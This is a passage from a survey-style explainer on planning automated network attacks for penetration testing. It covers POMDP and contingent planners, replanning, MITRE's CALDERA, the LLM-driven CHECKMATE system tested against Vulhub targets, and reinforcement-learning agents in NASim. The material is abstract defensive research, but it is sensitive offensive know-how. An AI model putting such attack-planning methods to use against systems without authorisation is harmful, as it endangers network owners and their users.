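2. **A group of subnets.** Within a group there may be several routes to a valuable subnet. The method lists them all and keeps the best.
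3. **A single subnet.** The method chooses which machine to attack first through the firewall. Once the attacker controls that machine, it can reach the others in the subnet directly.
4. **A single machine.** An ordinary POMDP solver plans the scans and exploits against one machine, and the method stores the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

Dividing the network into a tree introduces no error, but the second and third levels are approximations. If the best routes to two valuable subnets begin with the same steps, the method counts the cost of those steps twice. Within a subnet, it commits to one entry machine, although an attacker might do better to try the most promising exploit on every machine first. Both simplifications can only lower the estimated value of an attack, so the method never overestimates that value, provided that the single-machine solutions don't either.

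Committing to one entry machine would work badly on the network of twelve machines. Suppose the attacker considers machines 1 to 4 equally likely to have the flaw. The method picks one of them and gives up on the whole stage if that attack fails, so it gets in only a quarter of the time. An attacker that tried all four in turn would always get in.

Sarraute and colleagues measured much smaller losses on a network modelled on Core Security's own industrial tests. The network had an exposed area, a sensitive area and a user area, with one machine worth 9,000 and another worth 5,000. Each port scan or exploit subtracted 10 from the reward, and identifying an operating system subtracted 50. Fifty days had passed since the last test. They compared 4AL with a single POMDP for the whole network, using 2,000 simulated attacks to estimate each policy's quality. On average, 4AL earned 1.96% less reward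 than the single POMDP. The largest loss was 14.1%, with six machines and seven exploits.

The largest network in this comparison had six machines. The average loss rose steadily with the number of machines, from slightly below zero for one machine, which must be noise, to 4.37% for six. The method's speed is better established. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method always took less than 37 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Nobody could measure the loss at that size, because the POMDP for the whole network was far too large to solve.

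The rewards and costs in this test also give the attacker little reason to stop. When the reward is 9,000, an exploit that costs 10 is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 0.1%. The attacker in the two-exploit example gave up at 5% because success there was worth only 100. Hoffmann points out that it is unclear how users would set these rewards, although the result depends heavily on them. He would prefer to give each kind of attacker a budget and ask how likely the attacker is to reach its goal within that budget.

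### The attacker still has the map

The model hides much less of the network than its name suggests. The planner knows which subnets exist, how they connect, and what every firewall blocks, so it never wastes an exploit on a blocked port. Scans reveal only what runs on a machine, and the attacker has no action for discovering machines.

Sarraute and colleagues justify giving the planner a map of the network on the grounds that a network's structure changes rarely and its owner can easily record the changes. That is a fair assumption for a company's own testing tool, but an outsider would have to discover machines 5 to 12 after taking machine 3, and would learn the firewall's rules partly from failed connections. Because the planner knows the map, reviewers could disagree about whether it is white-box.

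In principle, a POMDP could also model the map as unknown, with an initial belief over possible networks as well as possible configurations. Hoffmann recommends keeping the map known because probabilities over whole network layouts are hard to specify and reason about.

It is unclear whether the extra calculation is worthwhile, even for an owner with an accurate map. The natural comparison is with Core Security's existing method of scanning first and planning afterwards. In 2012, Sarraute and colleagues called this comparison "an important open question" and said their next step would be an experiment. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* still described the answer as uncertain in 2019, and no direct comparison seems to have appeared since.

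In the 2012 experiment, the POMDP would probably have done better than scanning everything first. Identifying the operating system of all 100 machines would deduct 5,000 from a total reward of 14,000 before the attacker had scanned a single port. But this advantage depends largely on the researchers' choice to deduct 50 for each such scan. If the deduction were close to zero, the attacker would lose little by scanning everything first, though the POMDP would still have the advantage of revising its plan when an exploit failed.

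### When the defender changes the network

The models so far assume that configurations stay the same during an attack, so a scan result remains true throughout. Real administrators install patches and close ports, and do so faster if they notice an intruder. Hoffmann leaves the defender out to keep the problem simple, and adds that the attack is basically over once a defender notices it.

*POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) represents the defender by a single number, the decay factor *d*. At every step, each property of the network that the attacker is not acting on changes with probability *d*. When a property changes, it is equally likely to take any of its other possible values.

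This makes the attacker's knowledge become outdated. Suppose a scan finds a port open and *d* is 0.05. The probability that the port is open falls to about 67% after ten steps and about 56% after twenty, which is hardly better than a guess. A planner that accounts for this will scan shortly before it attacks and may repeat an old scan, which would be pointless on a static network. Scanning the whole network first becomes a worse idea, because many of the results will be out of date before the attacker uses them.

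An attacker doesn't usually know how quickly a defender works. Schwartz and colleagues therefore built one version of their attacker with a fixed *d* and another that learns *d* during the attack. The second version treats *d* as part of the hidden state, so its belief includes probabilities for the values of *d*. If changes occur more often than the attacker expected, the belief shifts towards higher values. Dividing the range of *d* into steps of 0.1 makes the state space ten times larger.

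They tested both versions in two small simulations. In the first, the attacker tried to take over a single machine with an unknown configuration. In the second, it tried to steal data from a workstation on a two-machine network, a task that took at least five actions. Each test consisted of 1,000 simulated attacks of up to 100 steps. In both simulations, the attackers faced either no defender or one that acted at random. The second simulation also included tests against a defender that planned its moves with its own POMDP.

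With no defender, an ordinary POMDP attacker did about as well as the new ones, although the version that learned *d* did slightly worse in the second simulation. Against both kinds of defender, the attackers that allowed for decay did significantly better than the ordinary one. The researchers gave the version with a fixed *d* some advantage by trying many values and choosing the best for each defender. But most values between 0.05 and 0.45 worked similarly well, and the version that learned *d* did about as well without this tuning.

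An attacker can also trust its knowledge too little. When *d* was 0.5 or more, the attacker repeated many actions to check facts that had not changed. When *d* was 0.7 or more in the first simulation, it sometimes kept repeating the same few actions and never tried the exploit that would have worked.

Schwartz and colleagues also gave one attacker, the "oracle", detailed knowledge of its opponent. It had planned against the POMDP defender's policy and could see the defender's next action before choosing its own. Against the POMDP defender, it did better than the other attackers, though those that allowed for decay, using a rough estimate of how often things change, also reached the goal every time. Against the random defender, the oracle could still see each next move, but it did worse than those attackers because it had planned for a different opponent.

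These simulations involve only one or two machines, and the random defender can replace a machine's entire operating system in a single step, which few administrators would do during an attack. The model also treats every property as equally likely to change, while a real defender would concentrate on the flaws that matter most. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models the contest between attacker and defender as a game in which both sides have beliefs. The attacker estimates which vulnerabilities the defender has patched, which machines it has compromised and how likely it is to be detected, and updates these estimates after each success or detection. The defender can see the patches in its own logs but must estimate how far the attack has progressed.

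Decay also affects an attacker that starts with a complete description of the network. In Schwartz and colleagues' model, with a *d* of 0.05, after ten steps such an attacker would be only about 67% sure that a port it had not checked since the start was still open.

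## How can attacks be planned without probabilities, or replanned as facts come in?

A POMDP planner needs a probability for every possible configuration, and these probabilities are hard to obtain. It can also handle only very small networks. One alternative is to record which configurations are possible, without their probabilities. Another is to make a new plan whenever the attacker learns something, instead of planning for every possibility in advance.

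### A belief without probabilities

In contingent planning, a belief is the set of states that the attacker considers possible. Suppose an attacker on the network of twelve machines has the map and knows that each stage has exactly one exploitable machine, but not which one. There are four possibilities for each of the three stages, so the initial belief contains 4³ = 64 states. Trying exploit A on machine 1 leaves 16 states if it works and 48 if it fails.

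Shmaryahu and colleagues define a contingent planning problem much like a classical one, but with a formula that describes all the possible starting states and an additional set of sensing actions. An ordinary action *a* changes every state in the belief *b*, while a sensing action observes one fact and splits the belief in two:

```
after an ordinary action:   { a(s) : s ∈ b }
after observing "true":     { s ∈ b : the fact is true in s }
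after observing "false":    { s ∈ b : the fact is false in s }
```

The attacker can use an action only if its preconditions hold in every state in the belief, and the attacker has reached the goal only when the goal holds in every state.

A plan is a tree of actions that branches after each sensing action, with one branch for each result. In the example, each attempt consists of an exploit and a check on whether it worked, and the goal is to control any one of machines 9 to 12. The attacker tries machine 1 first. If that works, it tries machine 5 next, and otherwise it tries machine 2. Written out in full, the tree has 4 attempts in the first stage, 16 in the second and 64 in the third, for a total of 84.

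Most of these are repeats. Once the attacker is inside, it no longer matters whether it came through machine 1 or machine 3, because it can reach machines 5 to 8 either way and knows nothing about them yet. Merging the equivalent branches leaves 12 distinct attempts:

```
try 1 ─ works ─┐  ┌──> try 5 ─ works ─┐  ┌──> try 9  ─ works ─┐
  │ fails      │  │      │ fails      │  │      │ fails       │
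try 2 ─ works ─┤  │    try 6 ─ works ─┤  │    try 10 ─ works ─┤
  │ fails      ├──┘      │ fails      ├──┘      │ fails       ├──> goal
try 3 ─ works ─┤       try 7 ─ works ─┤       try 11 ─ works ─┤
  │ fails      │         │ fails      │         │ fails       │
try 4 ─ works ─┘       try 8 ─ works ─┘       try 12 ─ works ─┘
```

The fourth attempt in each stage cannot fail, because by then only one state of that stage is left. With ten stages instead of three, the full tree would have about 1.4 million attempts and the merged plan only 40. Merging works this well because the stages are independent. If the planner could learn about the second stage from the first, it would have to keep some branches separate.

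The plan guarantees success in 3 to 12 attempts. Contingent planning cannot give an average, because that would require probabilities.

### Open and blocked routes

In 2018, Shmaryahu and colleagues published a version of Hoffmann's Canadian Hacker Problem that has no probabilities. As in the shortest-path model, each possible exploit is an arrow from one machine to another. An arrow is open if the target has the configuration the exploit needs, and blocked otherwise. The attacker knows all the arrows and what each one requires, but not which are open.

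The attacker can discover some of the hidden facts by scanning, such as whether a neighbouring machine runs a particular operating system or program. But it cannot scan for the flaw itself, because an administrator may have installed a patch that is invisible from outside. It can only find out by trying the exploit and then checking whether it controls the machine.

In the 2018 model, an exploit's preconditions include the target's operating system and software, so the attacker has to know both before it can attack. It can gamble only on whether the flaw is present. The POMDP policy in Sarraute and colleagues' workshop paper launched an exploit without first identifying the operating system, which the 2018 model would not allow.

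An ordinary contingent plan has to reach the goal from every state in the initial belief, which is impossible for most attacks. Suppose the attacker no longer knows that each stage has exactly one exploitable machine, so any of the twelve may or may not have the flaw. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. The attacker cannot get through in 721 of them, because at least one stage has no exploitable machine. An ordinary contingent planner would report that no plan exists, even though the attacker could succeed in the other 3,375.

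Shmaryahu and colleagues let the attacker give up only when no route to the goal exists in any of the states that remain possible. In the example, it can stop once exploit A has failed on all of machines 1 to 4. The POMDP models instead let the attacker give up at a cost, but somebody has to set that cost. Shmaryahu and colleagues point out that if giving up cost the same as any other action, the attacker would always give up immediately.

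The planner cannot take advantage of this rule by making success impossible, because exploits in this model never change a configuration. Whether a route exists is therefore settled before the attack begins. Shmaryahu and colleagues use this to prove that their rule is equivalent to planning only for the states in which the attacker can succeed.

The rule makes the attacker very persistent. In Sarraute and colleagues' two-exploit example, the attacker gave up after exploit A failed. A contingent planner would go on to try B, however small its chance of success. Such a planner suits a defender who wants to know everything a determined intruder could achieve, but it is little help in judging which attacks an intruder would consider worth the effort.

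### Small networks and two real ones

Shmaryahu and colleagues adapted an existing contingent planner that merges equivalent branches. It assumes that every untested arrow is open, finds the shortest path to a target, and focuses on the first machine on that path. It probes for the property that the largest number of that machine's possible flaws require, then tries the exploits that match. Once it controls the machine, it calculates a new path.

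They compared this planner with a POMDP solver on six tiny networks sampled from a scan of a real organisation. The attacker earned 1,000 for controlling a target and lost 1,000 for giving up when a route still existed. It also lost 0.1 for probing for an operating system and 1 for probing for a program, and the penalties for exploits came from the scanner's data. The table shows expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The last column gives results for a random version of the contingent planner, which presumably chose its actions at random.

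| Machines / programs / flaws | POMDP reward | POMDP time (s) | Contingent reward | Contingent time (s) | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 4 / 6 | 291.3 | 0.75 | 256.1 | 0.009 | 60.5 |
| 2 / 5 / 7 | 265.8 | 5.1 | 247.4 | 0.009 | −0.7 |
| 3 / 2 / 2 | 393.3 | 0.25 | 315.6 | 0.12 | −3.8 |
| 3 / 2 / 4 | 269.7 | 587 | 244.8 | 0.18 | −14.1 |
| 3 / 4 / 6 | 139.2 | 3,349 | 114.5 | 0.19 | −0.7 |
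| 3 / 5 / 7 | no result | no result | 104.4 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

The contingent planner earned between 80% and 93% of the POMDP solver's reward. In the fifth network, it took 0.19 seconds where the POMDP solver took almost an hour. (The text of the paper gives this network as one on which the POMDP solver fails, but the results show that it failed only on the sixth.)

The contingent planner loses some reward because it ignores costs and probabilities when choosing its steps, but the model's rewards also favour it. It never gives up while a route might exist, so it never incurs the penalty of 1,000, and scans reduce the reward so little that choosing them badly hardly matters. The POMDP's advantage would probably be larger if scans reduced the reward more and success earned a modest reward, as in the two-exploit example. Shmaryahu and colleagues call the rewards the weakest part of their model.

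Shmaryahu and colleagues also ran the contingent planner on scans of two real organisations' networks. The first had 35 machines, 2 operating systems, 50 programs and 60 types of flaw. The planner took 116 seconds to produce a plan with 1,435 steps. In their 2017 paper, they estimated that a POMDP for this network would have about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states.

The second organisation had 95 machines, 3 operating systems, 10 programs and 30 types of flaw. The planner handled this network, but its running time is unclear. The 2018 paper gives 3270 as both the running time in seconds (about 55 minutes) and the number of steps in the plan, and one of these figures is probably a copying error. The 2017 paper covers only the first organisation, so it cannot be used to check which figure is wrong.

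The plans may also be less complete than they appear. In the 2017 paper, the planner could probe a machine for an operating system it wasn't running, but it then followed only the branch for the real machine's response. The plan therefore branched only on whether exploits worked and skipped many configurations that the attacker would have considered possible. The 2018 paper doesn't mention this shortcut, but it reports the same 116 seconds for the first organisation, so it may have used it too.

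The attacker in these experiments also starts with a lot of information. It has the whole network map and a scanner's list of possible flaws for each machine, and only has to find out which flaws are real. The researchers assembled the map by running the scanner from one machine in each subnet and once from outside. They hid the real configurations among a few false possibilities, such as other operating systems found in the same subnet.

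They also removed every machine without a serious flaw before planning began. If a defender added forty such machines to the first stage to slow an intruder, this procedure would remove them all. So although the attacker has to scan, it never wastes time on a machine where the scanner found nothing serious.

The 2017 paper suggests that the map could be hidden too, with sensing actions added to reveal a controlled machine's neighbours. But Shmaryahu and colleagues expected that an attacker who knew nothing of the network's structure would have to "blindly tread" into it, which would make clever planning difficult. They left partial knowledge of the map to future work.

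### Assume, plan, act and plan again

A contingent plan prepares for every result of every scan, but an attack follows only one path through the plan. Planning only for the situation that has arisen avoids most of this preparation.

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) describes a planner that replans as facts come in, for contingent problems in general. It picks one of the states it considers possible and assumes that every observation will match that state. This turns the task into a classical planning problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. The agent follows the plan until an observation contradicts the assumption, then rules out every state that doesn't fit, picks another, and plans again.

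In the network of twelve machines, the planner might begin by assuming that machines 1, 5 and 9 have the flaw, and plan to attack those three. The attempt on machine 1 fails, which leaves 48 of the 64 states, so the planner might next assume machines 2, 5 and 9. If it continues in numerical order, it breaks into machines 3, 6 and 12 in nine attempts, replanning after each of the six failures. Each plan is a short list of actions, and the planner never has to build the full tree.

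Brafman and Shani's planner uses the assumed state only to predict observations. If it treated that state as the truth, it would never scan, because a scan would add no information. The agent must still know that an action's preconditions hold before taking it. If an exploit works on only one operating system, the plan therefore includes a scan to identify the system, along with a guess at the result.

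The planner can also assume that hidden facts are whatever would be most convenient. Bonet and Geffner (2011), in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, call this "planning under optimism" and prove that it reaches the goal under certain conditions. Two of the conditions are that the agent can never get stuck and that no action's effects depend on a hidden fact. The exploit in the 2018 model violates the second, because it gains control only if a hidden flaw is present, so their proof doesn't cover that model.

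Optimism is still fairly safe in that model because a failed exploit changes nothing. A wrong assumption wastes the attacker's time but never closes off a route. Optimism would be riskier if failed exploits could do damage. Suppose exploit A takes control of machine 3 if the machine runs an older version of a program, but permanently crashes the machine if it runs a newer one. An optimistic planner that assumed the older version, without having to check, could destroy the only way in. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that optimism is a poor strategy when the agent can't undo its mistakes.

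In their experiments, a planner of this kind solved 462 of 545 problems, mostly about moving around grids with hidden obstacles or objects. One problem it solved had more than 10⁴⁵ possible starting states. They did not compare it with planners that build complete trees, because those trees would have been too large.

However, replanning gives a defender less information than a complete contingent plan, which describes what the attacker would do in every configuration it considers possible. Replanning produces a single attack on the network as it is, so the defender doesn't learn what the attacker would have done if machine 3 had been patched.

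### Machines the attacker has never heard of

The planners described so far need a list, in advance, of what the attacker might find out. In the 64-state example, the attacker doesn't know whether machine 6 has the flaw, but it knows that machine 6 exists, which an intruder without a map of the network would not.

Miller, Alford and colleagues worked at MITRE on CALDERA, a tool that imitates an intruder who has already broken into one machine of a network. In *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), they argue that real intruders face "unbounded uncertainty", meaning that they can't list the possible results of an action before trying it. An exploit either works or fails, so a planner can prepare for both. But an intruder who looks for stored passwords on a machine may find logins for previously unknown people and machines, and no planner can prepare a branch for each of them.

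To express this formally, they replace the full set of facts *P* in the planning problem with *Fᵢ* ⊆ *P*, the facts that the attacker knows to exist at step *i*. The attacker may know that a fact exists without knowing whether it is true. For example, it can ask whether a user account belongs to an administrator only after discovering that account. Contingent planning and POMDPs deal with a fixed list of facts whose truth may be unknown, whereas here the list grows during the attack.

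Miller and colleagues conclude that the attacker should choose one good action at a time, in a loop:

1. Update what it knows about the network.
2. Find the actions that are possible now.
3. Build plausible plans from them.
4. Give each plan a score.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best plan.
6. Observe the result, and start again unless it has reached the goal.

A plan's score is the sum of the rewards for its actions, each divided by the action's position in the plan. An action worth 100 adds 100 to the score as the first step, 50 as the second and about 33 as the third, so the scoring favours plans in which actions with large rewards come early.

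The third step is the hard one, because the planner has to account for machines it hasn't found. An early version made up a complete network that agreed with the known facts and planned an attack on it. It did this many times and chose the action that came out best most often. In simulations, this did better than following a fixed sequence of actions or always taking the most rewarding next step. But making up whole networks was slow, and the more the planner guessed, the more mistakes it made. A second version guessed only a few missing details, such as who the administrators were. It performed considerably better but was still too demanding for the real tool.

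The version in CALDERA uses placeholders instead of guesses. To plan a scan for other machines, it adds one unnamed new machine to its model and plans as if the scan had found it. From machine 3, it could plan to scan, find some machine X, and attack X. Once it runs the scan and finds machines 5 to 8, it replaces the plan with one that names a real target. The defender doesn't have to supply a network map or a list of configurations, which was one of the design goals.

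There is little evidence that this works. Miller and colleagues say that CALDERA could take over entire laboratory networks, but they had not carried out "any rigorous trials". The planner tries all action sequences up to a fixed length, apart from some obvious repeats, so the computation grows very quickly with longer plans and larger networks. It also can't easily target one chosen machine, and instead takes valuable actions wherever it finds them.

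They also object that planning research focuses too much on exploits, since real intruders often move through a network using ordinary functions such as remote logins. The 2018 contingent model includes only exploits, and its attacker can never find a password on one machine and use it to log in to another.

### A planner that asks a language model

The MITRE planner still needs people to describe in advance what kind of result each action can have. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) leave part of that description to a language model. Their system, CHECKMATE, uses a method they call "classical planning+", in which the effects of an action can remain unspecified until the system has carried it out.

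CHECKMATE begins with very little information, such as the target's address, and a library of predefined actions with preconditions. It then repeats these steps:

1. The planner finds every action it could reach from the facts known so far, either immediately or after other actions.
2. For each of these, it works out a sequence that leads there and puts the first action of the sequence on a list.
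3. A language model picks one action from the list.
4. A language-model agent carries it out, using instructions that already specify the tool and the form of the command.
5. The planner adds the effects to its known facts. If the effects were unspecified, as they are for a scan, a language model or a simple program first translates the output into facts.

If the planner has already found a complete route to the goal, it follows that route instead. Otherwise, the loop continues until the attack succeeds or no untried actions remain.

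CHECKMATE keeps a single list of known facts and doesn't represent the alternatives, so it has no belief in either of the senses used so far. Unlike a POMDP planner, it therefore can't calculate whether a scan is worth running, and it relies on the language model to choose between scanning and attacking. The planner shows the model every available option and keeps track of what the model has already done. In the published algorithm, the list of facts only grows, so if the language model misreads a scan, the mistake stays in the list.

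Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CHECKMATE on 120 randomly chosen targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. They compared it with four open-source penetration-testing systems (PentestGPT, PentestAgent, CAI and AutoPentester) and three general coding agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with o4-mini, and Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro). They measured progress by eleven milestones, from finding the target's services to obtaining private data, and judged by hand which ones each system reached.

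CHECKMATE reached the seventh milestone, an interactive session on the target with an ordinary user's privileges, in 88% of its attempts. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that it improved success rates by more than 20% over Claude Code, the strongest of the other systems. The remaining systems rarely got past the fourth milestone, having a suitable exploit.

On 20 targets that both CHECKMATE and Claude Code could break into, CHECKMATE cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes, which was 53% less money and 54% less time than Claude Code. When the researchers ran each task three times, CHECKMATE succeeded in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so for 75% of tasks. CHECKMATE's costs and times also varied much less between runs.

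One case shows where the savings came from. CHECKMATE took three steps, scanning all the target's ports, identifying the exact version of the software and launching a matching exploit. Claude Code took 26. It scanned 100 ports, then 1,000, then a list of common ones before finding the relevant one, and it repeatedly abandoned one approach halfway through to start another.

CHECKMATE differs from Claude Code both in its planner and in its predefined actions, which contain expert knowledge about specialised tools. To check whether this knowledge explained the results, the researchers gave Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 tool descriptions. In a separate test, they had it keep a structured plan in a file. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CHECKMATE remained cheaper and faster on the 20 tasks compared. The researchers did not test the predefined actions without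 the planner, so it is unclear how much the planner contributes by itself.

Newer models may need less help to follow a strategy, but the problem remained in early 2026. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists keeping to a coherent strategy over many steps and deciding when to switch to another line of attack among the tasks that are difficult for current language models.

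The comparison also provides little evidence of how CHECKMATE would explore an unknown network, because each Vulhub target is a single vulnerable application. The tenth milestone was moving from one machine to another, but Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may offer no way to reach it. On the network of twelve machines, CHECKMATE would have to take control of machine 3, detect that it could now reach four more machines, and add them to its list of facts. The experiments tested CHECKMATE only on problems like breaking into machine 3.

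## How much is full knowledge worth in calculation and in simulation?

An attacker that knows a network should do better than one that has to explore it. Researchers can calculate this advantage exactly on a small network, but on larger ones they would have to run both attackers in a simulator and compare them.

### The value of full information

Let *V*(*b*) again be the most that an attacker with belief *b* can earn on average, and *V\**(*s*) the most it could earn if somebody told it that the state was *s*. Then:

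```
V(b) ≤ Σ_s b(s) V*(s)
```

The uninformed attacker's best plan earns some amount in each possible state, and *V*(*b*) is the average of these amounts, weighted by the belief. An informed attacker can follow the same plan and earn the same amounts, or switch to another plan if it is better for the true state. Its best result is therefore at least as good in every state, so its average is at least *V*(*b*).

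The difference between the two sides is the value of full information. It is never negative, and it is zero if one plan is best in every state. This assumes that the information is true and that the attacker makes the best use of it. An attacker that plans badly could do worse with a map than without one.

The two-exploit example with 100 machines shows where the value of full information comes from. Exploit A works on 20 of the machines and exploit B on four others. The uninformed attacker's best plan, trying A once on each machine and then stopping, is worth 10 per machine. An informed attacker attacks only the 24 machines it can take and gains a net 90 on each, which averages 21.6 over all 100 machines. Full information is therefore worth 11.6 per machine, of which 8 comes from not launching exploits that would fail and 3.6 from taking the four extra machines. A test that counted only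 the machines taken would show a rise from 20 to 24 and miss most of the benefit.

For a defender, a fully informed attacker is therefore the worst case, as it was in classical planning. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues, 2021) points out that assuming such an attacker tends to produce false alarms, because the analysis underestimates the effort an attack requires and finds weaknesses that real attackers are unlikely to discover. The inequality gives the direction of this error but not its size, which depends on the network.

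### Guessing and scanning on twelve machines

Suppose the attacker in the network of twelve machines has the map and knows that exactly one of the four machines in each stage has the flaw, with all four equally likely. Every exploit costs 10 and always works if the flaw is present.

An attacker that also knows where the flaws are needs three exploits, at a cost of 30. An attacker that guesses is equally likely to need one, two, three or four attempts per stage, an average of 2.5. Three stages therefore take an average of 7.5 attempts, at a cost of 75. Full information is worth the difference, 45.

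This is an average over 64 possible networks, and the saving on a single network can be very different. If the flaws are on machines 3, 6 and 12, an attacker that tries the machines in numerical order needs nine attempts, so full information saves it 60. If they are on machines 1, 5 and 9, full information saves it nothing, because all its guesses are right. A tester who used only one network could find an advantage anywhere from 0 to 90.

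If the attacker can also run a scan that costs 2 and shows whether a machine is exploitable, it scans the machines in each stage until it finds the right one. It never needs to scan the fourth, because three negative results already identify it. It therefore makes one, two, three or three scans with equal probability, an average of 2.25. On average, each stage costs 4.5 for scans and 10 for one exploit, so the whole attack costs 43.5 and the value of full information falls from 45 to 13.5.

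The attacker should scan when a scan costs less than the expected cost of a failed exploit. With four candidates left, an exploit fails three times out of four, so a scan is worthwhile at a cost of up to 7.5. The limit falls to about 6.7 with three candidates and 5 with two. The table gives the average cost for an attacker that follows this rule.

| Price of a scan | Average cost without prior knowledge of the flaws | Value of full information |
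|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 36.75 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 63.75 | 33.75 |
| 7.5 or more | 75 | 45 |

If scans are free and reliable, full knowledge is worth nothing, because the attacker can get it for itself at no cost.

### The map and the list together

These attackers all have the map. Suppose instead that an attacker knows only the twelve addresses and that it has to take three machines in a row. It doesn't know which machines belong to which stage or which one is the goal. It has no scans, and it can't tell from a failed exploit whether the flaw was absent or the machine was out of reach.

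With a vulnerability list but no map, the attacker knows that machines 3, 6 and 12 have the flaw but not the order in which they come within reach. It needs two attempts on average to find the first, 1.5 to find the second, and one for the last. With neither the list nor the map, it has twelve candidates for the first machine, eleven for the second and ten for the third, so it needs 6.5, 6 and 5.5 attempts on average. A machine that resisted an earlier attempt remains a candidate, since it may only have been out of reach.

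| What the attacker knows | Average attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Map and vulnerability list | 3 | 30 |
| Vulnerability list only | 4.5 | 45 |
| Map only | 7.5 | 75 |
| Neither | 18 | 180 |

The map saves 105 if the attacker has no vulnerability list, but only 15 if it has one. The list saves 135 without the map and 45 with it. Both rule out machines that are not worth attacking, so each saves less when the attacker already has the other. A tester who gave an agent both and then took away the map might conclude that maps hardly matter.

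### A limit on attempts

Many tests record only whether the attacker reaches the goal within a step budget. Suppose both attackers have the map, neither can scan, and the attack ends after six exploits. The informed attacker always succeeds, because it needs only three. The guessing attacker succeeds if it needs six or fewer attempts across the three stages, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible networks, or 31%. If the limit is raised to twelve, the guessing attacker always succeeds too.

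| Limit on attempts | Informed attacker succeeds | Guessing attacker succeeds | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 2% | 98 |
| 6 | 100% | 31% | 69 |
| 9 | 100% | 84% | 16 |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The network, the attackers and their knowledge are the same in every row. A tester could report that full knowledge makes almost all the difference or none, just by choosing the budget.

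The advantage of full knowledge depends on both the step budget, including what it counts, and the cost of scans. If the budget is a total cost of 60 rather than six exploits, an attacker that can scan at a cost of 2 always succeeds, because even its unluckiest attack costs 48. But if every action counts as one step, scanning a machine uses as much of the budget as attacking it, and the attacker is never better off scanning.

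### Learning to scan by trial and error

The calculations assume attackers that make the best possible decisions. On networks too large for exact planning, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from practice. It begins with more or less random actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought rewards. Each practice attack is called an episode. Nobody has to write down what every action does, but the agent may need millions of practice steps, so it usually trains in a simulator.

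*Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Zennaro and Erdődi, 2020) starts with a guessing problem much like the one above. A server has 64 ports, one of which leads to a vulnerable service, and the port changes from episode to episode. The agent can attack any port or run a scan that reveals the right one. Guessing would take 32.5 attempts on average. After about 200 episodes, the agent had learned to scan once and then attack, which takes two steps, only one more than it would have needed if told the port in advance.

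In a second version, with 16 ports, the defender sometimes noticed the scan and moved the service to another port. When the defender noticed every scan, scanning was useless and the agent could only guess. It took more than 16 steps on average, although an attacker that never scanned would need at most 16, because it still scanned from time to time and each scan moved the service, possibly to a port the agent had already tried. A scan can therefore set an attacker back considerably even when it takes only one step, and a learning agent may keep scanning anyway.

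### Full and partial modes in NASim

Much of the research on whole networks uses NASim (Network Attack Simulator), which can give the attacker full or partial knowledge of the network. In the fully observable mode, the agent sees the entire state of the network and the attack after every step. The documentation calls this "easy" mode and recommends it for getting started and for checking that algorithms work. In the partially observable or "hard" mode, the agent starts without knowing the location, configuration or value of any machine, and it learns from each action only the features that the action concerns. The actions and the format of the observations are the same in both modes.

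Even in the hard mode, the agent can see the address of every machine in its list of actions, as NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* explains. On the network of twelve machines, the list would include an attack on machine 9 from the first step, before the agent could have discovered that machine 9 existed. The developers did this because common learning algorithms use neural networks with a fixed number of outputs, one for each action. They acknowledge that a real tester may have to discover new machines, but they have no plans to add a mode that hides the addresses.

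The release notes in PyPI's *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* list a correction from December 2020, after which agents in partial mode see a machine's value only on the step in which they receive it. Before that, the simulator revealed more about these values than its designers intended, so older results in partial mode may rest on slightly different information from newer ones.

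The project initially gave its agents more knowledge. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the simulator, the agents knew the network's topology and the available scans and exploits, but had to learn which attacks worked.

### A network learned by heart

Training can supply the agent with knowledge that the simulator hides. Suppose an agent practises thousands of times on the same twelve machines, always with the flaws on machines 3, 6 and 12. At first it has to scan or guess. But attacks always succeed on those three machines and never on the others, so it eventually learns to attack the three immediately. Its attack then has a cost of 30, the same as a fully informed attacker's. The simulator is still in partial mode, but the agent's neural network now stores the map, the vulnerability list and the route.

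Simon and colleagues tested this with two groups of agents of the same design. One group trained on four fixed networks of five, six, seven and eight machines. The other trained in StochNASim, their extension of NASim, which generates a new network for every episode. Both groups trained for a million steps. The agents trained on fixed networks stopped improving after about 250,000, while the others needed the whole million.

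The first group earned an average reward of 195 on their own four networks but failed badly on 100 newly generated ones. The second group earned 167 both in training and on new networks. Simon and colleagues explain that the same scan always returns the same result on a fixed network, so an agent can memorise which action follows which observation, but these memorised pairings are wrong on a new network.

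The gap between 195 and 167 is an unreliable estimate of the value of knowing the network, because the two groups earned these rewards on different networks. An attacker could easily incur smaller penalties for its actions on four fixed networks than on the average generated one. Taking the two sensitive machines earns 200, so if both groups always took them, the first group lost about 5 to these penalties and the second about 33, net of small bonuses for such things as discovering machines. This fits the pattern of the calculations, in which knowledge mainly prevents wasted actions. A fairer estimate would need a fully informed attacker on the generated networks, which the experiment didn't include.

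### Remembering what the scans found

In StochNASim's partial mode, each observation disappears after one step. If the agent scans machine 2 for its operating system and then scans machine 3, the result for machine 2 is gone unless the agent can store it. The simulator also uses zero both for a service that is absent and for one the agent has not looked for.

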